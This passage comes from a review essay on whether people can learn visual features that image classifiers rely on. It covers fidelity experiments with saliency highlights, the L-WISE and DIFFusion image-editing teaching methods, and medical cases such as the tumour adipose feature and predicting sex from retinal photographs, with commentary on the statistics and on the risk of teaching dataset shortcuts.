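*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured fidelity, or how well people could predict a network's answers, whereas the experiments described so far scored people against correct answers or expert eye movements. Participants saw images labelled with the network's predictions, right or wrong, then predicted its answers for new images. Each of the three rounds had five training images and seven test images. Most groups saw highlights during training, but nobody saw them during the test, because a highlight can reveal the network's answer without teaching anything about how the network works. Participants could look back at the training examples, so they had less to remember.

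The study recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk, with about 30 in each group after screening. One of the three networks told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't separate by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the dog and fox tasks, the network had misclassified half of the images, so a person who named every animal correctly would score 50%. The table gives the average fidelity over the three tests for some groups. Saliency marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the network's score, and SmoothGrad averages that measure over several noisy copies of the image.

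| Highlights during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Eye-catching regions, unrelated to the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85% | 60% |

Highlights helped most with huskies and wolves. On the last test, people trained with Grad-CAM predicted the network's answer correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those trained without highlights. This is some of the clearest evidence that people can learn a model concept that differs from the ground truth. The concept was easy in one respect, since everyone can recognise snow and people only needed to discover that the network relied on it. A highlight on the background shows this quickly. Highlights that only marked eye-catching regions didn't help, so the benefit didn't come from the extra attention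 any overlay might attract.

With leaves, three highlighting methods significantly beat training without highlights. They led by 12 to 13 points after five images, but by only 4 to 8 points after fifteen. Each test had only seven images, so the scores are noisy, but the shrinking lead suggests that highlights mostly sped up learning that was happening anyway. Colin and colleagues did not balance the leaves between the network's right and wrong predictions, so people may have been learning the plant families as much as the network's concept.

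No type of highlight helped with the foxes, and people trained without highlights scored only slightly above the 50% they would get by naming the animal correctly. A highlight's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it explains the network, also did not predict how much it helped people. Researchers usually measure faithfulness by deleting the highlighted pixels and seeing how far the network's score falls, and the methods that did best on this measure were among the least helpful.

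### Where to look and what to see

Colin and colleagues suggest that highlights failed on the foxes because they show learners where to look but not which feature matters there. A learner who sees a bright patch over a fox's ear can tell that the ear matters, but not whether the network responds to its length, its outline or the colour of its edge. Location is almost enough to identify the feature when a husky is in the snow, but not with the foxes, whose ears look much alike.

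To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two categories looked, using a computed approximation of human judgements. Highlights were less useful when the regions looked more alike, and the fox regions looked very similar. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. Half of the fox images were the network's mistakes, and those may not follow any rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples. If so, describing the decisive feature in words would not have helped much either.

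Region swaps partly answer the objection. If the highlights mark the beak on both birds, the learner can compare them and see that one is hooked. But the learner still has to notice which difference matters, because two beaks may differ in both colour and shape. Vandenhende and colleagues also developed a way to name the attribute that mattered most, such as wing pattern. The named attribute distinguished the two species 75% of the time, but they did not test whether the names helped people learn. Other researchers alter the image to make the decisive feature more visible.

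More recent work on medical images gives some support to the idea that people benefit from knowing what to look for. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices practised diagnosing cancer from scans with an AI's help and then worked on new cases without it. Some were given only a nodule's location and its probability of being malignant. They still did better on the new cases than novices who had practised without AI, but they gained less than groups given fuller help. In an earlier study within the same project, that fuller help included the nodule's diagnostic features.

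The smaller gain may not be due to the location, because a probability is a more informative label than "cancer" or "no cancer", and novices could have learned from it without any highlight. A better trial would give every group the same labels and probabilities, add the location for some and the location plus a description of the feature for others, and then test everyone without help. Removing the help before the test is essential. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people learned to predict how an AI classifies curves, but the heatmaps stayed on the screen throughout the test, so we can't tell from their scores whether they could have predicted the AI from the curves alone.

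## Can altered images teach features that people miss in the originals?

Software can exaggerate an important feature, such as a dark edge on a fox's ear, instead of highlighting the whole ear. A learner who sees enough exaggerated ears may start to notice the edge. The lesson succeeds only if learners can then recognise the feature at its natural strength, so the test has to use unaltered images.

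### Networks that resist small changes

Tiny changes to an image that people can't see can completely alter an ordinary network's output. Finding the pixel change that most raises the network's score for a category therefore doesn't work as a way to exaggerate that category.

Talbot and colleagues avoided this problem with adversarial training. For each training image, the training program searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed image correctly. Researchers call the result a robust network. Invisible changes have little effect on its scores, so the changes that raise its scores tend to involve things people can see, such as the spots on a wing.

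The researchers first tested this on familiar animals. Sixty-two people identified 16 kinds of animal in photographs shown for 17 milliseconds each. They were right 75% of the time with the original photographs and up to 84% of the time with the enhanced ones. Standard tools for adjusting light and contrast, including the automatic setting in Adobe Lightroom, made no significant difference, although they changed the pixels more than the enhancements did. Changes computed with an ordinary network also had a negligible effect.

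The robust network's score for the correct category also predicted which photographs people would get wrong. For a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the photograph that was answered correctly has the higher score about 72% of the time, whereas chance would give 50%. The score predicted errors better than earlier measures of image difficulty, even when those were combined.

### How L-WISE builds a lesson

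L-WISE stands for "logit-weighted image selection and enhancement", a logit being the raw score a network gives a category. The method uses the correct category's score both to select easy images and to make images easier. To enhance an image *x*, it computes

$$x' = x + \underset{\lVert\delta\rVert < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\left(L_{\text{true}}(x+\delta) - \frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{c \neq \text{true}} L_c(x+\delta)\right)$$

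Here δ is the change to the pixels, $L_{\text{true}}$ is the score for the correct category, and the last term is the average score of the other categories in *C*. The method looks for the change that puts the correct category's score furthest ahead of that average. If a moth scores 4 for its own species and 3, 2 and 1 for the other three, its lead is 2. A change that moves the scores to 7, 2, 1 and 0 increases the lead to 6.

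The limit ε keeps the total change small. With pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 8 lets each value change by about 2% of the range if the change is spread evenly. The program finds δ by gradient ascent. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the lead, adjusts all the pixels in the direction that increases it, shrinks the total change if it exceeds the limit, and repeats.

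A lesson has eight blocks of 16 images. The limit on alterations is 8 in the first block and halves with each block until the sixth, and the last two blocks contain only unaltered images. The first block uses only the easiest 10% of images in each category, and this share grows by 15 percentage points per block until it reaches 100% in the seventh.

The experiments, including the one with animals, involved 521 people. After each lesson, learners took a test on randomly chosen, unaltered images. The tasks with four categories used invented labels such as "Ajax" and "Leda", so that nobody could guess the category from a name like "melanoma". In the colon task, learners had to tell a harmless polyp from a precancerous one.

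| Task | Guessing | Control group | L-WISE | Increase in margin above chance | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moth species | 25% | 47% | 60% | 58% | 20% shorter |
| Four skin lesions | 25% | 38% | 47% | 72% | 23% shorter |
| Two colon polyps | 50% | 63.5% | 68% | 33% | 22% shorter |

The paper's headline gains of 33% to 72% are increases in the margin above chance, equal to 4.5 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The moth and lesion results are solid, but the polyp result is less certain than its p-value of 0.023 suggests. Treating every answer as independent gives that p-value, but in pilot experiments accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of about 10 points. With that much variation and about 30 people per group, a gain of 4.5 points gives a p-value of about 0.08.

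Even with this help, people only partly learned each category. Their margin over chance was 47% of the maximum possible for moths, 36% for polyps and 29% for skin lesions.

### Easy images and their order

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Talbot and colleagues taught further groups with only the enhancement or only the easy images. They also tried each version with the images from the first six blocks in shuffled order.

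| Lesson | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Control: random, unaltered images | 47% | 38% |
| Enhancement that fades out | 58% | 45% |
| Enhancement, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Easy images first, unaltered | 49% | 44% |
| Easy images, shuffled, unaltered | 58% | 45% |
| L-WISE (both, in order) | 60% | 47% |

Enhancement alone raised accuracy by 11 points for moths and 7 for lesions, so people learned something from altered images that they could apply to unaltered ones. But unaltered easy images, shown in shuffled order, helped just as much.

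Limiting difficulty puts the easy images first and also makes the whole lesson easier. Under the published schedule, the average image in the first six blocks was at about the 24th percentile of difficulty, compared with the 50th for controls. Shuffling keeps the same images, so the benefit that remained after shuffling must have come from the images and not their order. The researchers had expected shuffling to remove much of the benefit, but for moths the shuffled lesson was significantly better than the ordered one, perhaps because learners kept seeing clear examples while they struggled with hard ones.

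Later simulations also suggest that the choice of images matters more than their order. Talbot (2026), in *Emulating and Enhancing Human Visual Perception and Learning with Image-Computable Models*, used a program to evolve sequences of 96 skin lesion images over 100 generations, keeping those that best taught a simple simulated learner. The best sequences used images that were easier than average throughout. Reversing their order reduced the simulated learner's accuracy less than half as much as replacing all the images with random ones. In a trial with 70 people, those who studied one of these sequences scored 43.9%, while those who studied random images scored 36.8%.

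Order matters more in some other tasks. Rubruck and colleagues also taught a group that saw only rule-following bugs in the first block and then more and more exceptions. In this group, 65% ended up following the full pattern, compared with 44% of those who saw a random mix, although both groups saw each bug equally often. Learners need to know the rule before an exception makes sense, but there is less reason to save a hard photograph of a moth for later if the photograph is simply unclear.

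Order also seems to matter for enhancement. Fading it out did 5 to 6 points better than shuffling it, but groups of 30 are too small to establish a difference of that size reliably. *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning* (2017) describes an earlier experiment by Pashler and Mozer that may explain why. Starting with easy examples helped only when other varying features obscured the one that mattered, and the advantage disappeared when participants knew in advance which feature to look for. Strongly exaggerating a feature at the start of a lesson may likewise help by showing learners what to look for, though *Benefits of fading* argues that this isn't the whole explanation.

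The full method scored only about 2 points above its best parts, a difference too small for an experiment of this size to detect. A large extra gain was also unlikely, because enhancement and selection both give learners images with a high score for the correct category. Enhancement raises an image's score, while selection picks images that already have a high one. In the animal experiment, enhancement helped less with photographs that were already easy, so it probably adds less to a lesson made up of easy images.

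### A trial with pathology residents

If selecting easy images works as well as altering them, the alteration may not teach anything of its own. The best evidence on this comes from two further trials in Talbot's 2026 thesis, which used a different form of enhancement. Learners first classified unaltered images of tissue. On the feedback screen, they could then switch between the original and an exaggerated version, which makes small differences easier to spot.

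The main trial recruited first-year pathology residents in the United States, and 121 of them completed at least one lesson and its first test. They studied 96 cases each of prostate and breast tissue. The assisted group saw exaggerated images and progressively harder cases, but never any from the hardest 40%. Controls saw random cases and no exaggerated images.

| Test | Control group | Assisted group |
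|---|---|---|
| Prostate, same day | 69.7% | 74.3% |
| Prostate, about two weeks later | 66.4% | 68.9% |
| Breast, same day | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| Breast, about two weeks later | 53.2% | 58.6% |

Only the first and last differences are statistically significant. Talbot suggests that the breast lesson was difficult enough to produce lasting learning, while the prostate lesson was too easy to do so. A simpler explanation is that the help raised scores by 3 or 4 points throughout and the rest of the variation is chance. Two months after the first lesson, the assisted group was still ahead on prostate tissue, by 66.5% to 61.8%, but by then it had received an extra lesson that the control group had not.

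The second trial taught the prostate task to 446 people without medical training. One group had the easier cases, one had the exaggerated images, one had both, and a control group had neither. All three forms of help improved accuracy, but the easier cases mainly helped with the easy half of the test, while the exaggerated images helped only with harder cases. On the hard cases, exaggerated images alone raised the odds of a correct answer by 43% compared with controls, which would raise a score of 45% to about 54%.

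Talbot classed cases as hard if the control group often got them wrong. Some of those errors will have been due to chance, which makes every other group look slightly better on these cases. But people who had only the exaggerated images also beat those who had both kinds of help, and this bias can't explain the difference. According to Talbot, the combined lesson left out hard training cases, so the exaggeration mostly emphasised features that were already obvious.

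This is the clearest sign that altered images can teach people something they would otherwise miss. The benefit is modest and appears, as expected, in cases whose features are hard to see without help.

### Editing one category into another

L-WISE makes an image more typical of its own category. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) instead turns it into a member of the other category, changing as little else as possible. A learner can see what changes when a monarch butterfly becomes a viceroy in the same pose.

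The method uses a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. An embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the image should contain, guides each step. The method works backwards from a real photograph to the noise that would reproduce it. It then shifts the photograph's embedding, *c*, towards the other category:

$$\hat{c} = c + \omega\,(\bar{c}_{\text{target}} - \bar{c}_{\text{source}})$$

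Here $\bar{c}_{\text{source}}$ and $\bar{c}_{\text{target}}$ are the average embeddings of the photograph's own category and the other category, and ω sets the strength of the shift. The model then runs forward again from the same noise, which preserves most of the individual's appearance, while the new embedding changes its category. The researchers needed only about 50 images per category for most of their datasets. They showed learners only edits that also changed the category assigned by a separate set of classifiers.

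Chiquier and colleagues tested the method on images of monarch and viceroy butterflies and on simulated images of gas around black holes. The black hole images came from two kinds of simulation that differ in how magnetic fields affect the gas. They report that experts had no established list of visual differences between the two kinds.

Three groups of ten student volunteers studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 images. One group studied only labelled images. The other two spent one minute on labelled images and two minutes on videos of images changing category, made with DIFFusion for one group and with the best rival method for the other.

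| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Labelled images and rival edits | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| Labelled images and DIFFusion edits | 90.8% | 87.8% |

DIFFusion's lead over labelled images alone is statistically significant in both tasks, but its size is very uncertain because each group had only ten people. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 points for black holes and 9 to 43 for butterflies. Videos of the rival edits didn't help, so the benefit came from what DIFFusion changed in the images and not from the video format.

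The butterfly result is striking because people who saw only labelled images scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The edits add a dark line across the viceroy's wing, a known difference that many learners had presumably overlooked. For black holes, the edits pointed to differences that Chiquier and colleagues say experts had not identified. One kind of simulation has more uniform wisps of gas, and the other has a more prominent bright ring. But people scored 78.6% without any edits, so novices could see much of the difference after three minutes. We also can't tell from the scores whether learners used the wisps, the ring or something else.

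### What else an altered image can teach

Exaggerating features too much can remove the benefit to learners. In a pilot of L-WISE with skin lesions, Talbot and colleagues started with an enhancement limit of 20 instead of 8. Learners' accuracy fell suddenly when the enhancement ended, and they did no better on the test than controls. The researchers suspect that people had learned to look for exaggerated features and couldn't find the subtler natural ones.

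Enhancement can also make a category look more uniform than it is. Strongly enhanced benign moles tend to become smooth, regular blobs. This makes them contrast clearly with melanomas, which are often irregular, but it hides how varied benign moles are, so a learner might mistake an unusual benign mole for cancer.

Some alterations add things that were not in the original image. In one enhanced photograph of an antelope, something like a second antelope appeared in the foreground. For the pathology trials, Talbot therefore used one large step of gradient ascent instead of many small ones. A single large step mostly strengthens patterns already in the image.

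Bias in the data is harder to remove because the alteration may reproduce it. When Chiquier and colleagues edited images of squirreltail, a grass that grows in dry places, into Canada wild rye, which grows in wetter ones, the background changed more than the plant. Someone who learned from those edits might do well on similar photographs but fail to identify a potted plant. L-WISE carries a similar risk, because enhancing an image of a melanoma may make it look more like the melanomas on pale skin that dominate its image collection.

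The same property makes edits useful for inspecting a dataset before anyone learns from it. A botanist who sees the background change will realise that the photographs differ in more than the plants. Researchers also use generated images to find out what medical models rely on.

### Whose concept do learners acquire?

All of these experiments taught people the ground truth and tested them on it, and none measured fidelity. The model's concept influenced the teaching only through the alterations to the images. If people learn from features that a network has exaggerated, they can see and use at least some of the features the network uses.

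Talbot and colleagues also used robust networks, whose features people were most likely to recognise, because earlier work had found that the image changes these networks produce make sense to people. They treat successful teaching as a further test of how closely such a network matches human vision. A positive result is therefore good evidence about robust networks but weak evidence about ordinary ones. DIFFusion is even further from teaching one classifier's concept. Its edits follow the average difference between two categories in a general-purpose embedding, and the classifiers only select which edits learners see.

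The changes computed with an ordinary network did not help people name familiar animals that they saw for 17 milliseconds. Nobody in that experiment had feedback on what the changes meant or practised looking for them. The experiment therefore measured what people notice immediately, and it doesn't show that people can't learn the features of ordinary networks.

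## Can clinicians learn diagnostic features that a model discovered?

Some medical models detect information in images that doctors did not know was there. For example, a network can judge a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists normally can't do. If doctors can learn to see the features such a network uses, they will gain a new skill, and microscope AI will have worked in at least one case.

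Teaching clinicians a feature that a model discovered takes five steps. First, a model makes accurate predictions that experts can't explain. Researchers then isolate a visible feature associated with those predictions, experts name it, and people learn to spot it. Finally, researchers compare the learners' judgements with the model's answers, which would show whether people have learned its concept, and with patients' actual diagnoses or survival, which would show whether the concept is worth learning. None of the studies described here made both comparisons, image by image, with the same learners.

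### Tumour cells next to fat

The most complete case comes from bowel cancer. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict which patients would die of the disease. They used images of stained tumour tissue from 3,652 stage II and III cases, along with each patient's survival time, but did not specify which visual features the network should use. They then tested it on two further sets of 1,239 and 738 cases. About 70% of the time, the network assigned a higher risk to a patient who died of the cancer within five years than to one who did not.

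Known risk factors, such as the tumour's grade and depth, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores. To find out what else mattered, the researchers cut the tissue images into small patches and ran 100,000 of them through a second network, trained to measure the visual similarity of ordinary photographs. A clustering algorithm then sorted the patches into 200 groups by appearance. The share of each tumour that fell into each group explained 73% to 80% of the variation in the risk scores.

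The patches in one group had an average risk score of 2.76, while the next-highest group averaged 0.97. Pathologists who examined typical patches from the top group saw small clumps of poorly formed tumour cells beside fat, so the researchers called this the tumour adipose feature. The amount of this feature in a tumour predicted five-year survival almost as well as the whole network did. In the same comparison between two patients, it was right 66% and 68% of the time in the two sets of test cases, compared with 70% and 69% for the network.

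The feature is a group of patches that one network represents as similar and the survival network scores as high risk, so it is not strictly part of the survival network. People who learn the feature have learned something that correlates closely with the survival network's scores, but the network may compute something different.

Five members of the research team, two of them tissue pathologists, then tried to learn the feature. They studied 50 examples from the group, half chosen as the most typical and half at random. Next they classified 50 practice patches and saw the algorithm's labels. The test had 200 patches, half of them from the group. The two pathologists matched the algorithm on 87% and 90.5% of the patches, and the other three on 90% to 95.5%.

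These are fidelity scores, because the labels came from the algorithm, and they are high for such a short lesson. But the conditions were favourable. The learners had helped to run the study, so they may already have been familiar with the feature. The other 100 patches were a random sample of tumour tissue, and many were probably easy to rule out because they had no fat near the tumour cells. The study also had no untaught group for comparison.

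The pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the patches, more often than either agreed with the algorithm. These figures imply that one pathologist disagreed with the algorithm on 26 patches and the other on 19, with 16 patches in common. If their disagreements had been unrelated, only two or three would have overlapped. The pathologists had probably learned a slightly different concept from the algorithm's, perhaps a more clearly defined one. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* found a similar feature made up of fat and inflammatory cells. It warns that a group of patches like this may mix several patterns, so that no precise definition fits them all.

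### Testing the feature on patients

In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested whether the feature was useful when pathologists scored it themselves. Two pathologists with 8 and 12 years' experience with gut tissue discussed the 2021 examples, studied images at several magnifications, and practised together on cases from their own hospital in Monza, Italy. They then examined glass slides from 258 other patients under an ordinary microscope, without knowing who had survived. For each patient, they recorded whether the feature was absent, present in one place, present in several, or widespread.

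Working separately, the two pathologists gave the same one of these four scores in 72% of cases. They agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90% of cases, but it was not widespread in most, so they would have agreed in about two-thirds of cases by chance. Their κ, the usual measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. L’Imperio and colleagues cite κ values of 0.23 to 0.28 for an established warning sign, tumour cells inside blood or lymph vessels, on slides with the standard stain. But these two pathologists had practised together, and others who learn from written guidelines might agree less.

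Within four years, 34 of the 63 patients with a widespread feature had died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with a widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of the other patients (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). The ratio was still 1.79 after also adjusting for age, sex, tumour grade and other factors. For deaths from the cancer itself, the stage-adjusted ratio was 2.29, but there were only 36 such deaths and the confidence interval was wide (1.09 to 4.70).

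Smaller amounts of the feature made no visible difference. The ratio was 0.91 when the feature appeared in one place and 1.00 when it appeared in several. The main planned analysis combined "several places" with "widespread" and found a ratio of 1.55, so all of the extra risk seems to come from the widespread cases. The pathologists also reviewed every disagreement together, so the survival figures are based on joint scores. A pathologist working alone might predict survival less well.

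This is good evidence that experts can learn a feature found with a model's help and use it to learn something true about patients at another hospital. It doesn't show how closely they matched the model, because L'Imperio and colleagues did not compare the pathologists' scores with the output of the survival network or the clustering algorithm on these cases.

Pathologists had also found much the same feature, which they call SARIFA, without a model. In SARIFA, tumour cells touch fat cells with no supporting tissue between them. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* links this sign to the model's feature, and SARIFA also predicts survival. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, a study of more than 4,000 patients, found that tumours in direct contact with fat were more common among those that deep-learning models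 rate as high-risk.

This makes the feature more credible as a sign of disease, although every study in the meta-analysis *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* was retrospective. But it also makes the teaching result less surprising. People could already see tumour cells and fat, and some had noticed that contact between them mattered. The model helped researchers find an overlooked combination of familiar things, which is much easier to learn than a pattern people have never perceived.

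### Sun damage around a skin lesion

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues similarly used a model to direct people to something they already knew. An earlier study had shown that AI was better than experts at recognising pigmented actinic keratoses, growths caused by long sun exposure. To find out why, the team made Grad-CAM highlights for a network that sorts skin lesions into seven categories. The highlights put more weight on the surrounding skin when the network predicted actinic keratosis, with an average background-to-lesion ratio of 0.48, compared with 0.32 for the other categories.

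The researchers concluded that the network was picking up sun damage in the surrounding skin, which is always present around actinic keratoses but not around every other kind of lesion. They suspected that people miss this clue because they concentrate on the lesion itself. Their paper, *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, calls this habit "visual entrenchment". However, the highlights showed only a location, and the dermatologists interpreted it as sun damage. The network might instead have used the colour of the skin or some other feature of the background.

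The learners were 189 fourth-year medical students in Vienna. They heard a 30-minute introduction to skin imaging and diagnosed 25 photographs, 6 of which showed actinic keratoses. A lecturer then told them about the sun-damage clue, and they diagnosed the same photographs again. They correctly identified 32.5% of the actinic keratoses before hearing the clue and 47.3% afterwards. Across all 25 photographs, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 59.1%.

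The experiment had no control group, and students may do better the second time they see a photograph. But nearly all of the gain, about one extra correct answer per student, came from the six photographs of actinic keratoses, and general practice should have helped with the other 19 too. The average score on those 19 didn't fall, as it would have if students had simply started calling everything an actinic keratosis.

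Because the hint named one diagnosis, it may still have led students to reconsider that diagnosis, whether or not they could see any sun damage. Tschandl and colleagues could have checked this by giving a second group an equally specific but useless hint. They also scored the students only against the true diagnoses and did not measure fidelity.

### A patient's sex in the retina

Identifying a patient's sex from a retinal photograph has little medical use, but it is a good test of whether clinicians can learn from a model because ophthalmologists don't already know how to do it. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network on about 3,300 photographs of healthy retinas. When the network compared one male and one female eye, it gave the male eye the higher "male" score 66% of the time on one set of new photographs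 and 73% on another.

The researchers used highlights and generated images as a source of ideas, not as explanations. The highlights fell mainly on the blood vessels and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. When the researchers altered photographs so that the network rated them as more likely male, thick vessel-like tubes appeared and the disc became more prominent. From these observations they listed 14 possible measurable differences between men and women. Nine were statistically significant in 100 new photographs, and five of those were significant again in another 400. In men, the vessels were longer in total, had more junctions and branches, and covered more of one quadrant of the retina, and the area around the disc was darker.

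In the first 100 photographs, men had a significantly larger optic disc, but in the next 400 the difference was small and no longer significant. Without this second check, ophthalmologists might have learned a false sign.

Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images then took a lesson of about 15 minutes. They saw a short presentation on the differences and practised choosing the male eye in 50 pairs of photographs, with feedback. They took a test of 100 pairs, without feedback, before and after the lesson.

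| Group | Before the lesson | During practice | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at chance and gained about 14 points. There was no control group here either, but repeating a test without feedback is unlikely to help people who were guessing that much. The learners' scores were also unusually close together. Luck alone would give a standard deviation of nearly 5 points on 100 independent pairs, but the actual figure was about 4 in both groups. The average gain therefore doesn't come from some people learning the task while others didn't. Years of experience with retinal images made no difference, which Delavari and colleagues take as a sign that the hard part is finding the feature, not learning to use it.

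What people learned is less clear. The published differences between men and women are small. If the measurements follow bell curves, someone who counted vessel junctions perfectly would choose correctly in about 58% of pairs. Someone who used all five features perfectly would reach about 65% if the features were unrelated, and probably less in practice, because junctions, branches and total length largely measure the same thing. The learners did at least that well by eye. They may have learned something beyond the five features from the practice pairs, or the test photographs may have shown clearer differences than the 400 used for checking.

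Delavari and colleagues point out that the learners did about as well as the network, but the study did not measure fidelity. Their network was also weak by the field's standards because they had few photographs. They cite a 2018 network, trained on nearly 1.8 million images, whose published score corresponds to choosing correctly in 97% of pairs. The study does not show how much of the gap between the learners and that score people could close.

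In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), the same group then studied patients with retinal damage from diabetes to find out whether the damage looks different in men and women. Knowing this would be more useful to doctors than being able to tell the sexes apart.

### Features that experts could not explain

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, focused on isolating and naming features. They trained classifiers for eight tasks using retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. For each task, they also trained an image generator to reproduce the images while preserving the classifier's response. The generator had many internal settings, each of which changed one aspect of the image. An algorithm adjusted these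 settings one at a time and kept those that most often changed the classifier's answer substantially. This produced animations, each showing one feature growing stronger or weaker in a patient's image.

A panel of engineers, social scientists and clinical specialists then tried to explain each animation. Some features were familiar, such as an enlarged heart in abnormal X-rays and dilated veins in the retinas of smokers. Others were new but plausible. For example, the classifier for poorly controlled blood sugar responded to paler eyelid margins. The panel suggested that the paleness might reflect changes in the eyelid's oil glands, which are more often diseased in people with diabetes.

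In other cases the experts could see the change but could not describe it clearly or explain it. The process from model to clinician usually stops here, but a teacher can build a lesson from such images without naming the feature, so people may still be able to learn it. Lang and colleagues did not try to teach any of their features.

Suitable images are becoming easier to produce. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes generated retinal images that ophthalmology experts could hardly distinguish from real ones. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* already uses generated images in medical education, but for pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, which doctors know how to recognise.

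Predicting race from chest X-rays is the best-known case without an accepted explanation. Lang and colleagues trained a classifier to do this, similar to one Gichoya and colleagues described in 2022, and found three features that affected its predictions. The classifier was more likely to predict that a patient was Black if the bones stood out more, and less likely if the upper lungs were larger or the collarbones sat higher. The panel thought the last two probably reflected differences in health care and in how staff took the X-rays, although the effect of the collarbones was the opposite of what they expected. They warned against drawing a biological conclusion from the finding about bones, because race is a social category and the data did not record people's environments.

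Researchers have found visible differences that affect the classifier, but they don't know how much of its accuracy these differences explain or whether a person could use them. Doctors have little reason to learn to guess a patient's race from an X-ray, but knowing the features would help developers check whether a diagnostic model depends on race.

The method also linked more visible blood vessels behind the retina to eyes that the classifier judged to be male, the reverse of what earlier research had suggested. The panel suspected that the men and women in the dataset differed in short-sightedness or pigmentation. What a doctor would learn about male and female eyes therefore depends partly on the researchers' photographs and method.

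| Study | How researchers isolated the feature | Who learned it | Compared with the model? | Compared with facts about patients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wulczyn and colleagues | Clustering of tissue patches | Five members of the team | Yes, with the clustering algorithm | Not the learners' scores |
| L’Imperio and colleagues | Adopted the 2021 feature | Two pathologists | No | Yes, with survival |
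| Tschandl and colleagues | Highlights | 189 medical students | No | Yes, with diagnosis |
| Delavari and colleagues | Highlights and generated images, then measurement | 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts | Overall accuracy only | Yes, with recorded sex |
| Lang and colleagues | Generated images | Nobody | No | No |

### The danger of teaching a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in a particular dataset for reasons unrelated to the disease. For example, a hospital might use a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, and the machine might leave a mark on every image. If the mark appears on 80% of abnormal X-rays and 20% of normal ones, a trainee who diagnoses by the mark alone will score 80% on a test with equal numbers of each. At a hospital that uses the machine equally for all patients, the same trainee will score 50%.

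Neither accuracy nor fidelity will reveal the problem if the model also relies on the mark. The trainee will even predict who is likely to die, because patients who need a bedside X-ray are sicker.

Lang and colleagues found something close to this. The brightness of a chest X-ray affected whether their classifier called it abnormal, and the panel thought that portable machines might be the reason. (They describe the suspicious images as over-exposed in one place and under-exposed in another, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.)

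A test at a second hospital would expose a shortcut that comes from one hospital's equipment, but it would miss some others. Lang and colleagues' classifier for low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, responded to eyeliner. In many places, low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. A doctor who already knows a patient's age and sex would probably learn nothing more from the eyeliner. To check this, researchers would have to compare haemoglobin in women of similar ages with and without eyeliner.

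Other shortcuts could directly harm patients. The classifier for poorly controlled blood sugar associated a pale ring around the cornea with better control. This was puzzling at first, because the ring is more common in older people, whose blood sugar tends to be higher. The panel thought this was because the photographs came from an eye-screening programme that sends its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remain are unusually healthy. A doctor who had learned to find the ring reassuring would be misled when assessing almost any other group of patients.

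The tumour adipose feature has passed several of these tests. It predicted survival in a second country after adjustment for age, stage and other known factors, and other pathologists had independently found a similar sign. It is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one laboratory's slides, though it could still be a marker of some unmeasured cause.

The skin study shows why researchers can't simply reject every feature that lies outside the lesion. The skin around an actinic keratosis was informative because sunlight damages it and also causes the lesion. If clinics had tended to photograph these lesions next to a ruler, the highlights might also have fallen on the background, and students would have learned to look for rulers. Highlights alone can't show whether a background feature is related to the disease or to how the images were made, so someone who understands both has to decide.

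Clinical experience may not be enough to protect doctors from a shortcut they have been taught. In another part of their study, Tschandl and colleagues showed 155 participants, most of them doctors, an AI's probabilities for each diagnosis. Genuine probabilities raised their accuracy by a median of 9.5 points. When the researchers altered the probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell by a median of 6.3 points, and even the most experienced participants did worse. A false sign that doctors have learned to look for would be harder to withdraw than this on-screen advice, which a hospital can switch off.

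## Can people learn a model's own judgements outside medicine?

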